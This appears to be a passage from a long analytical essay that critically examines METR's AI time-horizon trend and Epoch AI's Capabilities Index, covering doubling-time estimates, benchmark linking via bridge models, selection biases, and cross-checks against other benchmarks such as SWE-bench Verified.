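The new doubling time since 2023 is a fifth shorter than the old one. It is still within the old confidence interval, but this is only limited reassurance. As METR points out, the interval shows how much the result might vary with an entirely new set of tasks, and 155 of the 228 tasks in TH1.1 come from the old suite. Changing part of the suite should move the trend less than replacing all of it. Some of the difference may come from the choice of models, since the two fits use overlapping but not identical sets. In its March 2026 note on modelling assumptions, METR calls the choice of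 tasks the main source of uncertainty in its results, ahead of any choice in the analysis. METR says the choice of tasks often changes a horizon by a factor of two in either direction.

The doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days, but this is only weak confirmation of the long trend, because METR didn't remeasure GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. Their tool-calling software would have needed large changes, so METR carried their old horizons over into what it calls a hybrid trend. The points with the most leverage are therefore identical in both fits. The two versions of GPT-4 lie close to the average release date, where even a 57% fall in horizon barely changes the slope. In a series that runs to Claude Opus 4.5, applying METR's published revisions to the frontier models from GPT-4 onwards shortens the long doubling time by only about 3%.

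If METR had measured the three oldest models again and their horizons had also halved, the doubling time since 2019 would have dropped to about 178 days. But rerunning them on TH1.1 could not have properly tested whether their horizons would halve, because all 73 new tasks come from HCAST, where GPT-3 scores zero, and the 66 short tasks are still the only ones GPT-2 can attempt. A proper test needs a second set of short tasks, written and timed by other people.

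### The seam between short and long tasks

Three parts of the measurement change between GPT-3.5, released in March 2022, and GPT-4, released a year later. The tasks that matter most change from single questions to agent work, the people METR timed change from its own employees to contractors, and the models tested change from substitutes, used for GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, to originals. The apparent speed of progress also changes in the same few years.

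| Stretch | Horizon | Doublings | Days per doubling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 to GPT-3.5 | 2.4 to 36 seconds | 3.9 | 287 |
| GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 | 36 seconds to 5.4 minutes | 3.2 | 115 |
| GPT-4 to GPT-4o | 5.4 to 9.2 minutes | 0.8 | about 560 |
| GPT-4o to o3 | 9.2 to 110 minutes | 3.6 | 94 |

Taken literally, the table shows slow growth for three years, a leap in 2022, more than a year of near standstill and then the fastest growth on record. Some of this may be real, since GPT-4 was by most accounts a large advance. But the leap occurs where the method changes, and any mismatch between the two methods would produce an apparent leap or hide a real one.

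The long trend depends heavily on this seam. About four fifths of the information about its slope comes from the difference in average horizon between the three old models and the nine newer ones, and the rest comes from growth within each group. If horizons on one side of the seam are too long by a factor of two relative to those on the other, the correct doubling time is about 185 or 234 days, depending on which side is too long. The smallest gap METR found between contractors and maintainers was a factor of five. If every task above the seam was rated too long by that factor, the doubling time would be about 280 days, compared with about 240 in the two-point calculation.

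One check is to fit a line that can jump once between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 but has the same slope on both sides. With METR's published horizons, the best fit has a jump of about one doubling and a doubling time of about 230 days. But the plausible range for the jump runs from a twofold drop to an eightfold rise, so the data are compatible with no mismatch at all. Adding models won't narrow this range much unless they come from before 2023. Adding tasks that take between 15 seconds and four minutes would help more, because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 could both attempt them in the same format.

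The seam can't explain the faster growth since 2024, because METR measured all the models involved on the same longer tasks. Estimates of the change differ. In August 2025, Ryan Greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* put the doubling time at about 135 days in 2025, 185 in 2024 and 210 historically. After the TH1.1 revision, *METR Time Horizons* estimated that horizons were growing about tenfold a year (doubling about every 110 days), compared with about threefold before 2024 (about every 230 days). Both sets of estimates imply that the long-run average understates the recent pace, and later models support this. Cotra (2026) calculated in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the 2019–2025 trend implied a horizon of somewhat under 20 hours by the end of 2026, but Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours in February 2026.

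Measuring how much growth has sped up requires a reliable figure for the earlier years, but the estimate of slow growth before GPT-3.5 comes entirely from three models and 66 short tasks. If GPT-2's horizon was 1 second instead of 2.4, the doubling time from GPT-2 to GPT-3.5 falls from 287 days to about 217, and much of the difference from later years disappears.

### Errors in the human times

METR's bootstrap leaves out uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. In November 2026, ErnestScribbler added this uncertainty, allowing for failed attempts, small numbers of attempts and tasks whose length METR had only estimated. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation.

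The doubling time changed little because counting failed attempts lengthened the horizons by similar proportions, between 28% and 47%. Even if the smallest increase applied to GPT-2 and the largest to o3, the gap between them, nearly twelve doublings, would grow by only a fifth of a doubling. An error has to affect short and long tasks very differently to change the slope noticeably. The check is good evidence against the complaint that noisy human times invalidate the trend, although a 10% change in 207 days is still about 21 days.

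ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had given the harder tasks to more skilled people, and asked METR for the data. If the people who timed one-minute tasks were typical professionals, but skill rose steadily with task length until those who timed two-hour tasks worked twice as fast, the two-hour tasks would take a typical professional four hours. The horizon would then have doubled about every 153 days from GPT-4 to o3, instead of every 176. Some bias of this kind is plausible because Kwa and colleagues at METR tried to give tasks to people with suitable skills. METR could settle the question by releasing anonymous identifiers that show which person attempted which tasks, as long as enough people attempted both short and long ones.

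### Exponential or faster than exponential

A straight line on METR's chart means exponential growth, with a constant doubling time. If the line bends upwards, the doubling time is shrinking. Jonas Moss tested both possibilities in *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* by fitting four curves to the models' abilities over time. All four predicted results left out of the fitting about equally well, but their forecasts are very different. The dates in the table are the average estimates for 50% horizons.

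| Curve for ability | One-month tasks | 125-year tasks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Straight line (exponential horizons) | September 2028 | July 2032 |
| Power law | January 2028 | June 2030 |
| Quadratic | November 2027 | December 2029 |
| Levelling off | Almost never | Almost never |

Moss also tried a curve that reaches infinity on a particular date. The estimated date hardly differed from the starting assumption, so the data contain almost no information about it.

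Moss had used only TH1.1, which leaves out the models before GPT-4. Kwa replied that data back to 2019 should rule out some of the curves, and guessed that a straight line or a slightly upward-bending power law would fit best. Moss then combined TH1 with TH1.1 and found that the four curves still fitted about equally well. The models before Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced a visible kink that no single smooth curve fitted well. Moss concluded that there was little reason to go back so far and that recent points matter more for a forecast.

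Moss's refit supports the narrower claim that the early data don't settle the trend's shape. Those data are still useful because they show how unusual the recent pace is. A kink in the trend suggests that something changed once, whereas a bend suggests that growth will keep accelerating. Kwa and colleagues think that training models to act as agents may explain the speed-up since 2024, and note that this could be a one-time gain that fades when developers run out of easy improvements. *METR Time Horizons* also forecasts a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of computing budgets and can't keep growing faster than the rest of the budget.

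The evidence for a bend is also weakest at the ends of the series, where it matters most. In the fit to 12 models, GPT-2 is about half a doubling above the straight line and o3 a full doubling above it, while GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o are well below, as an upward curve would produce. But halving GPT-2's horizon to remove lucky guesses puts it half a doubling below the original line. The newest models' horizons are uncertain because these models complete most of the suite. Cotra gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, more than three and a half doublings, and Kinniment and colleagues reported in November 2026 that AI capabilities are becoming harder to measure.

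A critic of the chart makes a more basic objection, that METR's method almost guarantees an exponential. The critic recovered the trend from the models' overall success rates, without using the results on individual tasks. This works because METR spreads its task lengths fairly evenly over a logarithmic scale, from seconds to hours, so each extra percentage point of success moves a model about the same distance up that scale. If success rates rise by a steady number of points each year, horizons double at steady intervals. The critic is right that the spacing of the tasks affects the shape of the curve. The same scores on tasks of one hour, two hours, three hours and so on would suggest a different curve. But the method doesn't force success rates to rise steadily, and the chart would have gone flat if models had stopped improving in 2023.

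The trend also depends on how ability is measured. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* defines a model's horizon as the longest task on which it is more reliable than METR's human testers, instead of using a fixed 50% success rate. This horizon doubles every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for METR's 50% horizon over the same period. Comparing models with people is sensible because people also fail long tasks, but the result depends on how often METR's testers failed. Kwa and colleagues think many of those failures came from a payment scheme that encouraged people to give up early. By METR's usual method, the testers have a horizon of only about 1.5 hours, even though METR paid them to spend up to eight hours on a task.

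The definition can also make steady progress in a model's success rates appear as explosive growth. The new horizon is the task length at which the model's success curve crosses the human one. When the two curves are close together on long tasks, a small improvement in the model moves the crossing point a long way. If the model is at least as reliable as people at every length, the curves never cross and the horizon is infinite.

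## Joining many benchmarks into one capability index

METR's long trend depends on three old models and 66 short questions. Epoch AI avoids relying on either by estimating each model's capability from existing scores. Those scores come from dozens of benchmarks of very different difficulty, and most models have been tested on only a few, so the first step is to put the benchmarks on one scale.

### The Rosetta Stone model

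Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method. They predict the score of model m on benchmark b as

score(m, b) = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b))

Here C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, and σ is the same logistic function that METR uses for time horizons. A model should score 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. The slope, α_b, measures how quickly scores rise as models improve, and it is steeper when the benchmark's questions are closer in difficulty.

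The method resembles item response theory, which is used to analyze exams, but it uses scores on whole benchmarks instead of answers to single questions. The software starts with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1, then adjusts them to make the squared differences between predicted and actual scores as small as possible. A small penalty discourages extreme values. The formula contains no release dates, so it does not force capability to rise steadily over time.

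Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs, and used them to estimate 253 numbers.

Benchmark scores alone don't determine the scale. Adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged, and so does doubling them all and halving the slopes. Ho and colleagues therefore set the difficulty of one benchmark, WinoGrande, to 0 and its slope to 1. WinoGrande is a common-sense test from 2019 in which the model works out which of two things a sentence refers to. On this scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65.

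### How one bridge model affects the result

Suppose that two tests both have a slope of 1, and that only one model has taken both.

| | Older test | Newer test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Old model | 40% | no score |
| Bridge model | 90% | 10% |
| New model | no score | 70% |

With a slope of 1, the difference in capability between two models is the difference in their log-odds, log(s / (1 − s)), where s is the score. On the older test, the log-odds are −0.41 for the old model and 2.20 for the bridge model, a gap of 2.60 units. On the newer test, they are −2.20 for the bridge model and 0.85 for the new model, a gap of 3.04. The old and new models are therefore 5.65 units apart, although no test has been run on both.

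Suppose better prompting lifts the bridge model from 10% to 20% on the newer test. The second gap shrinks to 2.23 units and the total to 4.84, so the measured rate of progress between the old and new models falls by 14%, even though neither model's score has changed.

Prompting has this effect only when it is uneven across the two tests. If the same improvement had also raised the bridge model from 90% to just over 95% on the older test, the two changes would have cancelled out. Evaluators should therefore test a bridge model in the same way on both tests, but this is hard with published scores, because the older one may come from a developer's paper and the newer one from someone else's software years later. Ho and colleagues note that their external scores generally don't use the same scaffold for every model.

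If the older test has four options per question, correcting for lucky guesses lowers the old model's score from 40% to 20% and the bridge model's from 90% to 87%. This widens the total gap from 5.65 units to 6.30. Ignoring guesses makes the trend too flat, as it does in METR's series.

The example also assumes the slopes are known. If the newer test had a slope of 2, the same scores would put the bridge and new models only 1.52 units apart, and the total would be 4.12. A single bridge model isn't enough to detect this error, because estimating the newer test's slope takes at least two models with scores on both tests, and preferably many more.

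Two indices can be impossible to compare directly even when they share most of their models. According to *Epoch AI*, a page of notes on the organisation, Anthropic runs its own version of Epoch AI's index with about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal. Anthropic's results can't be compared directly with Epoch AI's because too few scores connect the internal benchmarks to the public ones.

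### What the paper's own tests found

The best models improved by 0.55 units a year from 2023, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.45 to 0.67. When Ho and colleagues dropped benchmarks at random and refitted the statistical model 100 times, the median rate was 0.54 and 95% of the results fell between 0.43 and 0.64. Using a different benchmark to fix the scale, or requiring a different minimum number of scores per model, changed the estimated capabilities little. A straight line that stops at 0% and 100% fitted the scores as well as the sigmoid did.

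They also looked for signs that developers tune models to particular tests. They compared benchmarks that at least one leading developer had published results for with benchmarks that none had. Models came out 0.12 units more capable on the first group, equal to about two and a half months of progress, but random splits of the benchmarks often produced gaps as large. The comparison covered only benchmarks from 2024 onwards, so it can't show whether developers tuned earlier models to older tests.

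Adding models released before 2023 changed the rate most, lowering it by about a quarter, from 0.55 to 0.42 units a year. Including the early years also slows METR's trend. This agreement is useful because Epoch AI's early scores are unrelated to METR's short tasks, but it is based on only about 100 old scores.

Ho and colleagues also used simulated data to test whether the method could detect a sudden acceleration. When every simulated model began improving twice as fast, the method usually detected the change within two to three months with moderate noise. But it raised false alarms in 38% of simulations with no acceleration, and in as many as 54% under some conditions. Ho and colleagues recommend using it to flag possible accelerations for further investigation.

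Even these simulations were easier than the real problem. They generated scores with the same sigmoid that the method assumes, and each simulated model had scores on a random quarter of the benchmarks, whereas real evaluators don't choose tests at random.

### How Epoch AI builds the index

According to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*, the Epoch Capabilities Index now uses 59 benchmarks and gives scores for 264 models.

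| Where the scores come from | Benchmarks | Examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Epoch AI's own tests | 13 | FrontierMath, chess puzzles |
| Other organisations' leaderboards | 32 | Humanity's Last Exam, METR's time horizons |
| Developers' reports | 14 | LAMBADA, GSM8K, WinoGrande |

Epoch AI added the tests in the last row to widen the range of difficulty. They include LAMBADA and GSM8K, which METR had left out of its own series. Epoch AI also added METR's time horizons to the index after its launch, so the two series are no longer fully independent, although one benchmark among 59 can't have much influence.

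Before fitting the model, Epoch AI rescales multiple-choice scores so that random guessing counts as zero. It also corrects for known errors in a test. It found faults in 43% of the questions in the first version of FrontierMath's main tiers, so a model that scored 57% would now get full marks. If the test's slope stayed the same, this correction would widen the gap in estimated capability between models with raw scores of 10% and 40% by about a third. Fitting a steeper slope can offset some of that increase.

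When a model has several scores on one benchmark, for example at different levels of thinking effort, Epoch AI takes the highest. This reflects the model's best performance but favours models with more attempts. Recent models often have several effort settings and GPT-4 had none, so the rule probably makes the trend slightly steeper.

*Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) replaced the original least-squares fit, mainly to estimate uncertainty better. The new method produces a range of plausible values for each model, and the published score is their average. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, it also estimates how noisy each benchmark is and includes a model only if at least four of that model's scores fall between 10% and 90%.

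Epoch AI then rescales the scores so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. These anchors are 0.84 units apart in the original paper, so one of the paper's units is about 24 index points, and 0.55 units a year is about 13 points a year. The anchors have no error bars, so any uncertainty about how far apart they are shows up in the error bars of all the other models.

Benchmarks of the same difficulty can have very different slopes. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine learning problems, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, both have a difficulty of 145.4. A model needs about 35 more index points to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, but only about 13 on ARC-AGI. A benchmark with a shallow slope is therefore useful for comparing a wider range of models, but small errors in its scores change the index estimate more. Taken alone, the rise from 10% to 20% in the linking example would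 be worth about 10 index points on WeirdML and 4 on ARC-AGI.

### The latest scores

Epoch AI found that the highest score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first models trained to reason at length. The best models without that training improved by 6 points a year.

| Model | Released | Index score | 90% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8–130.1 |
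| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130 | anchor |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 140.9–143.7 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | anchor |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 153.1 | 151.3–155.1 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | 159.0–164.9 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3–165.8 |

The record has risen quickly since then. Epoch AI's newsletter of November 11, 2026 put Claude Fable 5.2 at 174 and GPT-6 Astra at 169. If the record had risen 14 points a year from Claude Fable 5's score, it would have reached only about 168 by then.

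### The missing years before 2023

GPT-2 and GPT-3 don't appear in the index because Epoch AI leaves out all models released before 2023. In the comments under *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a reader called this a mistake. The reader argued that today's benchmarks will saturate too, and that extending the series back through older, saturated tests would show whether the method can handle saturation. Epoch AI replied that it already includes many old tests and that nothing technical prevents it from adding older models. But it has few scores for those models, and it thought the resulting noisy estimates could mislead people.

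Epoch AI later relaxed the rule for *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, which required only three scores for models from before 2023. Even so, only two data points from 2019 and 2020 qualified, so the analysis starts in December 2021. Nine of its 149 models date from before 2023. The least certain score is for OPT-1.3B, a small Meta model from 2022, which scored 50 with an interval from 10 to 119, a range equal to nearly eight years of progress at the current pace.

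The leading models of the time have narrower intervals, but they are still wide. Gopher, a DeepMind model from December 2021, scores 104, with an interval of 82 to 110. In the same fit, GPT-3.5 scores 119 (104 to 122) and GPT-4 scores 126 (115 to 133). With intervals this wide, the index can show that GPT-4 was probably better than GPT-3.5, but only roughly by how much.

Retrospective scoring could fill part of this gap without any new questions. HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can pick the most sensible ending to a passage, came out six months before the full-sized GPT-2, and LAMBADA is also older than that model. An evaluator could run GPT-2 and a range of newer open models on these and similar tests with the same prompts. That would provide several bridge models for the early years.

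### Scores that are missing for a reason

About four fifths of the possible scores were missing from the original data. Missing scores do little harm when evaluators skip a test because a model would obviously fail it, since a score near zero reveals little about capability. They do more harm when developers run a test and leave out a disappointing result, because the remaining scores make the model look better than it is.

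Epoch AI accepts that developers may pick flattering results, but replies that its own tests and independent leaderboards limit this bias because they include both good and bad results. This is a good answer for recent models but a weaker one for early models, which get most of their useful scores from developers' reports on the 14 older benchmarks. If selective reporting raised the early scores, the long trend is too flat.

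The effect is probably small. The best score rose by roughly 65 points between late 2021 and November 2026, so lowering the starting score by 3 points would raise the average yearly rate by about 5%.

### Benchmarks chosen because they were hard

Epoch AI notes that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, so it looks for tests that current models haven't mastered. When builders have filtered a test against the best models of the time, those models are poorly suited to linking that test to other benchmarks.

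In the linking example, suppose the bridge model would score 20% on a fair selection of hard questions, but scores 10% because the builders removed some of the questions it answered correctly. The measured gap between the old and new models is then 5.65 units instead of 4.84, which is 17% too large. A long series needs several such links. Random errors would partly cancel out along the chain, but this error would make the trend steeper at every link.

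The bias is much smaller when benchmark builders filter their questions against a model that isn't one of the bridge models. WinoGrande and HellaSwag filtered their questions against language models from 2018 and 2019, which the index leaves out. Using many bridge models also reduces the bias, because builders usually filter against only a few of them.

Dropping benchmarks at random, as Ho and colleagues did, is a weak check on this problem, because if most test builders choose questions that current models get wrong, the remaining benchmarks share the bias. A better check would be to compare the rate of improvement on filtered benchmarks with the rate on tests that people wrote for other purposes, such as school exams.

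Ho and colleagues think their method overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because nearly all models score close to zero on them. The first models to do well on these benchmarks may then be rated too highly until more results are available.

### One number for many skills

A single capability number predicts most scores fairly well, explaining 81% of the variation on average for benchmarks with more than 40 scores. The exceptions show where models specialise. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, which consists of real software fixes. On GeoBench, which involves working out where a photograph was taken, several Claude models did worse than predicted and Gemini models did better. Greg Burnham, in an analysis for Epoch AI that Ho and colleagues cite, found that a second dimension explained much of the remaining variation and called it "Claudiness",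 meaning strong coding with weak vision and mathematics.

*A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) replaces the single number with four: fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities, and "Legacy QA", which covers older question-and-answer tests. Legacy QA matters most for a long series because its separate axis suggests that the tests used in 2021 measure a partly different skill from the tests used now.

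Suppose that models up to GPT-4 improved mainly at answering questions and that later models have improved mainly at working as agents. As a bridge model, GPT-4 then does well on the older tests and badly on the newer ones, and both results widen the measured gap between old and new models. The index adds the earlier progress in question answering to the later progress in agent work, so over the whole period it can rise faster than either skill did.

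METR's series has a similar change in the same years, from single questions to long tasks, so the two series could share this distortion even though they use different methods.

The choice of benchmarks also determines which skills the index measures. Ho and colleagues say their benchmarks are probably biased towards mathematics and reasoning. They also warn that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight, even though the questions and answers would be the same. Epoch AI's current method gives noisy benchmarks less weight, but unlike METR's weighting of task families, it does not adjust for overlap between benchmarks.

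### Scores that move when the data change

Epoch AI fits all its models and benchmarks together, so adding a model or benchmark can change every score except the two anchors, though Epoch AI expects the changes to be small. The table compares the fit used in its acceleration analysis, which covered models up to December 2025, with the 2026 fit used for its figure of 14 points a year.

| Model | Earlier fit | 2026 fit | Change |
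| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2 | 152.0 | 153.3 | +1.3 |
| o3 | 146.8 | 147.1 | +0.3 |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 125.8 | 126.2 | +0.4 |
| LLaMA-65B | 109.0 | 109.7 | +0.7 |
| LLaMA-7B | 91.4 | 96.0 | +4.5 |
| Cerebras-GPT-13B | 72.9 | 82.3 | +9.4 |
| DeepSeek Coder 1.3B | 51.7 | 62.9 | +11.1 |

The leading models hardly moved, while the weakest ones gained up to 11 points. The new benchmarks may explain this, though the earlier fit also included some models from before 2023 and Epoch AI changed its statistical method. But the pattern is to be expected on a scale anchored at 130 and 150, because a small change in the estimated slopes of the easy tests has a larger effect on scores farther from the anchors.

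The relevant models for the long trend are about as capable as the best systems of late 2021, which scored between 104 and 109. The scores of later models in that range rose by less than 2 points, enough to lower the average rate of increase since 2021 by about 3%. A series starting with GPT-2 could need much larger revisions.

Adding data on older models can also change the estimate of recent progress. When Ho and colleagues included models from before 2023, the estimated gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5 shrank from 1.05 units to 0.99, although neither model had new benchmark scores.

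Epoch AI plans to keep Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 as it adds benchmarks, but says it may revisit these values. Anyone forecasting that the index will reach a certain number should therefore record which version they mean. A forecast that compares two models in the same version is safer.

### Whether equal steps mean equal progress

Epoch AI describes the index's scale as linear, so in theory a rise from 100 to 110 is as impressive as one from 140 to 150. A straight line on the chart means steady progress only if this is true. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* includes the index among the measures that show a recent acceleration, and that interpretation also requires the scale to be linear.

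On a test with a slope of 1 in the paper's units, each extra unit of capability multiplies the odds of a correct answer by about 2.7. A model that scores 50% would score 73% with one more unit and 88% with two. The two steps are equal only in the sense that the formula defines the unit this way. Nothing outside the formula shows that they took the same effort or are equally useful.

The data also only weakly constrain the spacing of the scale. If the scale were gradually stretched until a unit at the top was twice as long as one at the bottom, halving the slopes of the hard benchmarks would leave the predicted scores almost unchanged, because each benchmark covers only a short part of the scale. A clipped straight line also fits as well as a sigmoid, which is further evidence that the data don't settle the spacing. A gentle bend in the trend could therefore come from the choice of formula.

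Measuring tasks in human time doesn't solve the problem either, because Nguyen and Fithian found a flat stretch in METR's data. One reader of Epoch AI's announcement argued that when progress is steady, the index is still more likely to rise in a straight line than the logarithm of METR's horizon is, because the index draws on more varied data. That variety protects the index against an odd stretch in any one set of tasks, but not against a change that affects most benchmarks at once, such as the shift from questions to agent work.

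### Tying the scale to people

An index score of 150 has no meaning by itself. Ho and colleagues suggest comparing differences in score with jumps between familiar models, such as from GPT-4 to GPT-5, but they admit that people's impressions of models are vague and that it is hard to say what a system two such jumps ahead could do.

They also converted capability into METR's time horizons. They fitted the conversion to about 60% of the models in METR's data and tested it on the rest:

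horizon in minutes = exp(3.69 · C_m − 4.58)

The match was close (R² = 0.85), and better than for most single benchmarks. The formula gives GPT-5 a horizon of about 3 hours, compared with METR's 2 hours 17 minutes. At the index's launch, Epoch AI estimated that a gain of roughly 5 points corresponds to a doubling of the horizon. At 14 points a year, the horizon would double about every 130 days.

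The conversion also allows a rough check on METR's short tasks. When Ho and colleagues included older models, they estimated a capability of 1.01 for a later version of GPT-3 that OpenAI tuned to follow instructions. This converts to a horizon of about 26 seconds, between the 9 seconds that METR measured for GPT-3 and the 36 seconds for GPT-3.5. The result relies on sparse early data and on extending the formula well below the capabilities of the models they mainly used to fit it. Still, it makes a tenfold error in METR's early horizons look less likely.

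*A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* places groups of people on each of its four scales. On scientific knowledge and reasoning, models have passed every human group, though the article notes that this may reflect breadth of recall more than the ability to do science. On agentic capabilities, the best models reached the level of a skilled generalist around the summer of 2026. On fluid intelligence, they have probably passed the average person but not human experts. If that trend continues in a straight line, they will pass the top groups in 2027 and 2028.

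These results are easier to understand than a single index number, and they show how much one number can leave out. They are also less stable. In four of the ten runs, the model converged to a different solution that placed the human groups slightly differently and moved the dates by a few months to years.

METR now has its own index, the MCI, and Kinniment and colleagues describe its modelling method in an appendix to their November 2026 update. Any index that estimates difficulty from the models' own results is useful to METR because it can rank models on tasks that nobody has timed, which include most of METR's longest tasks. METR would still have to time people on some of the long tasks to convert a score into hours of human work.

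## Checking the trend on other tasks and later models

METR wrote its short tasks knowing how recent models had scored on longer ones, and Epoch AI looks for benchmarks that are hard for current models. Testing models on tasks written by other people can show whether METR's choices distorted the trend. Testing models released after METR published the trend line can also show this, because nobody could have picked tasks to suit scores that did not yet exist.

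### Nine benchmarks from other builders

The main check on other tasks is METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (July 2025). METR took nine existing benchmarks that had published scores for many leading models and some indication of how long the tasks take people. It fitted the same kind of curve as in its own series, but this time it allowed for lucky guesses, which it had not done when calculating GPT-2's horizon.

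The results for science questions, mathematics contests and competitive programming resemble METR's own. In these fields the best models had horizons of 50 to 200 minutes or more, and these doubled every two to six months. On tasks that involve operating a computer through its screen or a web browser, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew at a similar rate. Tesla's driver-assistance system improved much more slowly, with a doubling time of about 20 months. METR found no field in which growth was clearly slower than exponential.

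If two fields improve at the same rate, a gap between their horizons can be expressed as a delay. A horizon 50 times shorter is 5.6 doublings behind, or almost two years at four months per doubling. METR did find that computer use was about two years behind the other fields.

These horizons are rougher than the ones METR measures itself. Many leaderboards publish only a model's overall percentage, which isn't enough to show how quickly its success rate falls as tasks get longer. For these, METR used the average rate from its own suite, where each doubling of task length multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.8. Under this assumption, a model that succeeds at 90% of tasks that take people 30 minutes has a horizon of more than six hours, but its horizon is under two hours if the odds of failure actually rise 3.3-fold per doubling. On LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems,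 METR could compare this shortcut with a proper fit, and the shortcut made the trend too steep. On METR's own suite, the shortcut usually gave horizons within 25% of the originals.

The human times matter just as much. On practice papers for the AIME, horizons doubled about every three months, one of the fastest trends. No one timed people on these questions. METR assumed that the hardest of the 15 questions takes five times as long as the easiest and that together they fill the exam's 180 minutes, which gives about 5 minutes for the easiest and 24 for the hardest. METR then adjusted the times for failure, estimating that a good contestant gets the easiest question right 98% of the time and the hardest 10% of the time. Dividing by those success rates, as METR did with another benchmark, leaves the easiest question at about 5 minutes but raises the hardest to four hours.

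The adjustment is defensible, since a question that nine in ten good contestants miss is harder than its solving time alone would suggest. But it widens the range from 2.3 doublings to 5.6. Without it, the same scores would give a doubling time of roughly seven months instead of three.

METR also left out benchmarks on which length hardly predicts difficulty. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 82% of questions about videos shorter than two minutes and 67% about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extrapolating from those results puts its time horizon beyond 1,000 minutes of video, which would mean very little. The price of a freelance programming job also hardly predicted whether o1 could do it. Dropping such cases is sensible, but it limits the study to fields where a time horizon is meaningful.

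Other people wrote these tests, so METR could not have shaped the questions to fit its trend, but its choice of tests could still skew the results. METR needed benchmarks with scores for many leading models, and those tend to be the ones that developers care about and try to improve on. METR also warns that people may build benchmarks in fields where they expect progress within months, which would bias the study towards fast-moving fields.

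The study also offers little evidence about the years before 2023, where METR's choices matter most. METR's series goes back to 2019, but the one for LiveCodeBench begins with Claude 3 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from March 2024. GPQA (graduate-level science questions), SWE-bench Verified and the two computer-use tests came out in mid-2023 or later, so earlier models would need retrospective scores on them too. MATH, a collection of contest problems, came out in 2021, after GPT-2 and GPT-3. METR lists classic image-recognition tests as a possible way to build a longer record. So far, the nine benchmarks support METR's recent doubling time but provide no check on its results for the three oldest models.

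### The timing error in SWE-bench Verified

On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bug fixes, METR's 2025 paper found a doubling time of about 70 days, a third of the 207 days in its main series. Much of that difference probably comes from the human completion times.

OpenAI asked engineers to estimate how long each fix would take someone who knew the code, in bands such as "under 15 minutes" and "one to four hours". METR needed a single number for each band to fit a curve, so it rated the shortest band at about 4 minutes, close to the geometric mean of 1 and 15. But METR's contractors took about 33 minutes on average for those fixes, while their times for longer fixes matched the estimates.

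Underestimating the length of only the short tasks makes the trend look too steep. Weak models can do some of the short fixes and almost none of the long ones, so their horizons depend mainly on the rating of the shortest band. Rating that band at 4 minutes instead of 33 makes their horizons about eight times shorter. Strong models' horizons change much less because they are near the longer bands, where the ratings are about right. The weak models came out earlier, so the error lowers the start of the trend more than the end.

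As a rough calculation, suppose one model succeeds at half the fixes in the shortest band and a later model succeeds at half of those in the one-to-four-hour band. The later model is 4.9 doublings ahead using ratings of 4 minutes and 2 hours, but only 2.2 ahead using the contractors' times of 33 minutes and about two and a half hours. Switching to the contractors' times would raise the doubling time from 70 days to nearly 160, close to the 172 days that METR found on its own longer tasks since 2023. Only a few contractor timings support this correction, but it would remove most of the disagreement between the two benchmarks.

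Both sets of times could be right if one reflects how long maintainers take and the other how long newcomers take. The gap is about half an hour regardless of the task, which may be the time an outsider needs to learn the code. If so, the same model scores give a doubling time of 70 days with maintainers' times and about 160 days with newcomers' times. The 160-day figure is the fairer one to compare with the trend on METR's own suite, because METR times newcomers on most of those tasks.

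### Messier tasks and ordinary work

One can also use METR's own tasks to check whether the trend depends on clean problems. On tasks under an hour, success rates rose by about 40 percentage points on both the messier half and the cleaner half.

On METR's curve, the same gain in percentage points can represent more progress when models start from a lower success rate. A rise from 10% to 50% multiplies the odds of success by 9, while a rise from 30% to 70% multiplies them by about 5.4. Since models started lower on the messier half of the tasks, the same gain in points suggests that they improved there at least as fast. This is good evidence against the idea that tidy tasks created the trend, at least within the modest range of messiness in METR's tasks.

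The scoring method makes a larger difference. METR reports on its live chart's page that agents perform substantially worse when reviewers judge their work as a whole than when an automatic test scores it. A program can pass its tests and still be unusable. METR's November 2026 update included tasks that depend on judgment. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Hong found a similar shortfall with Epoch AI's office work.

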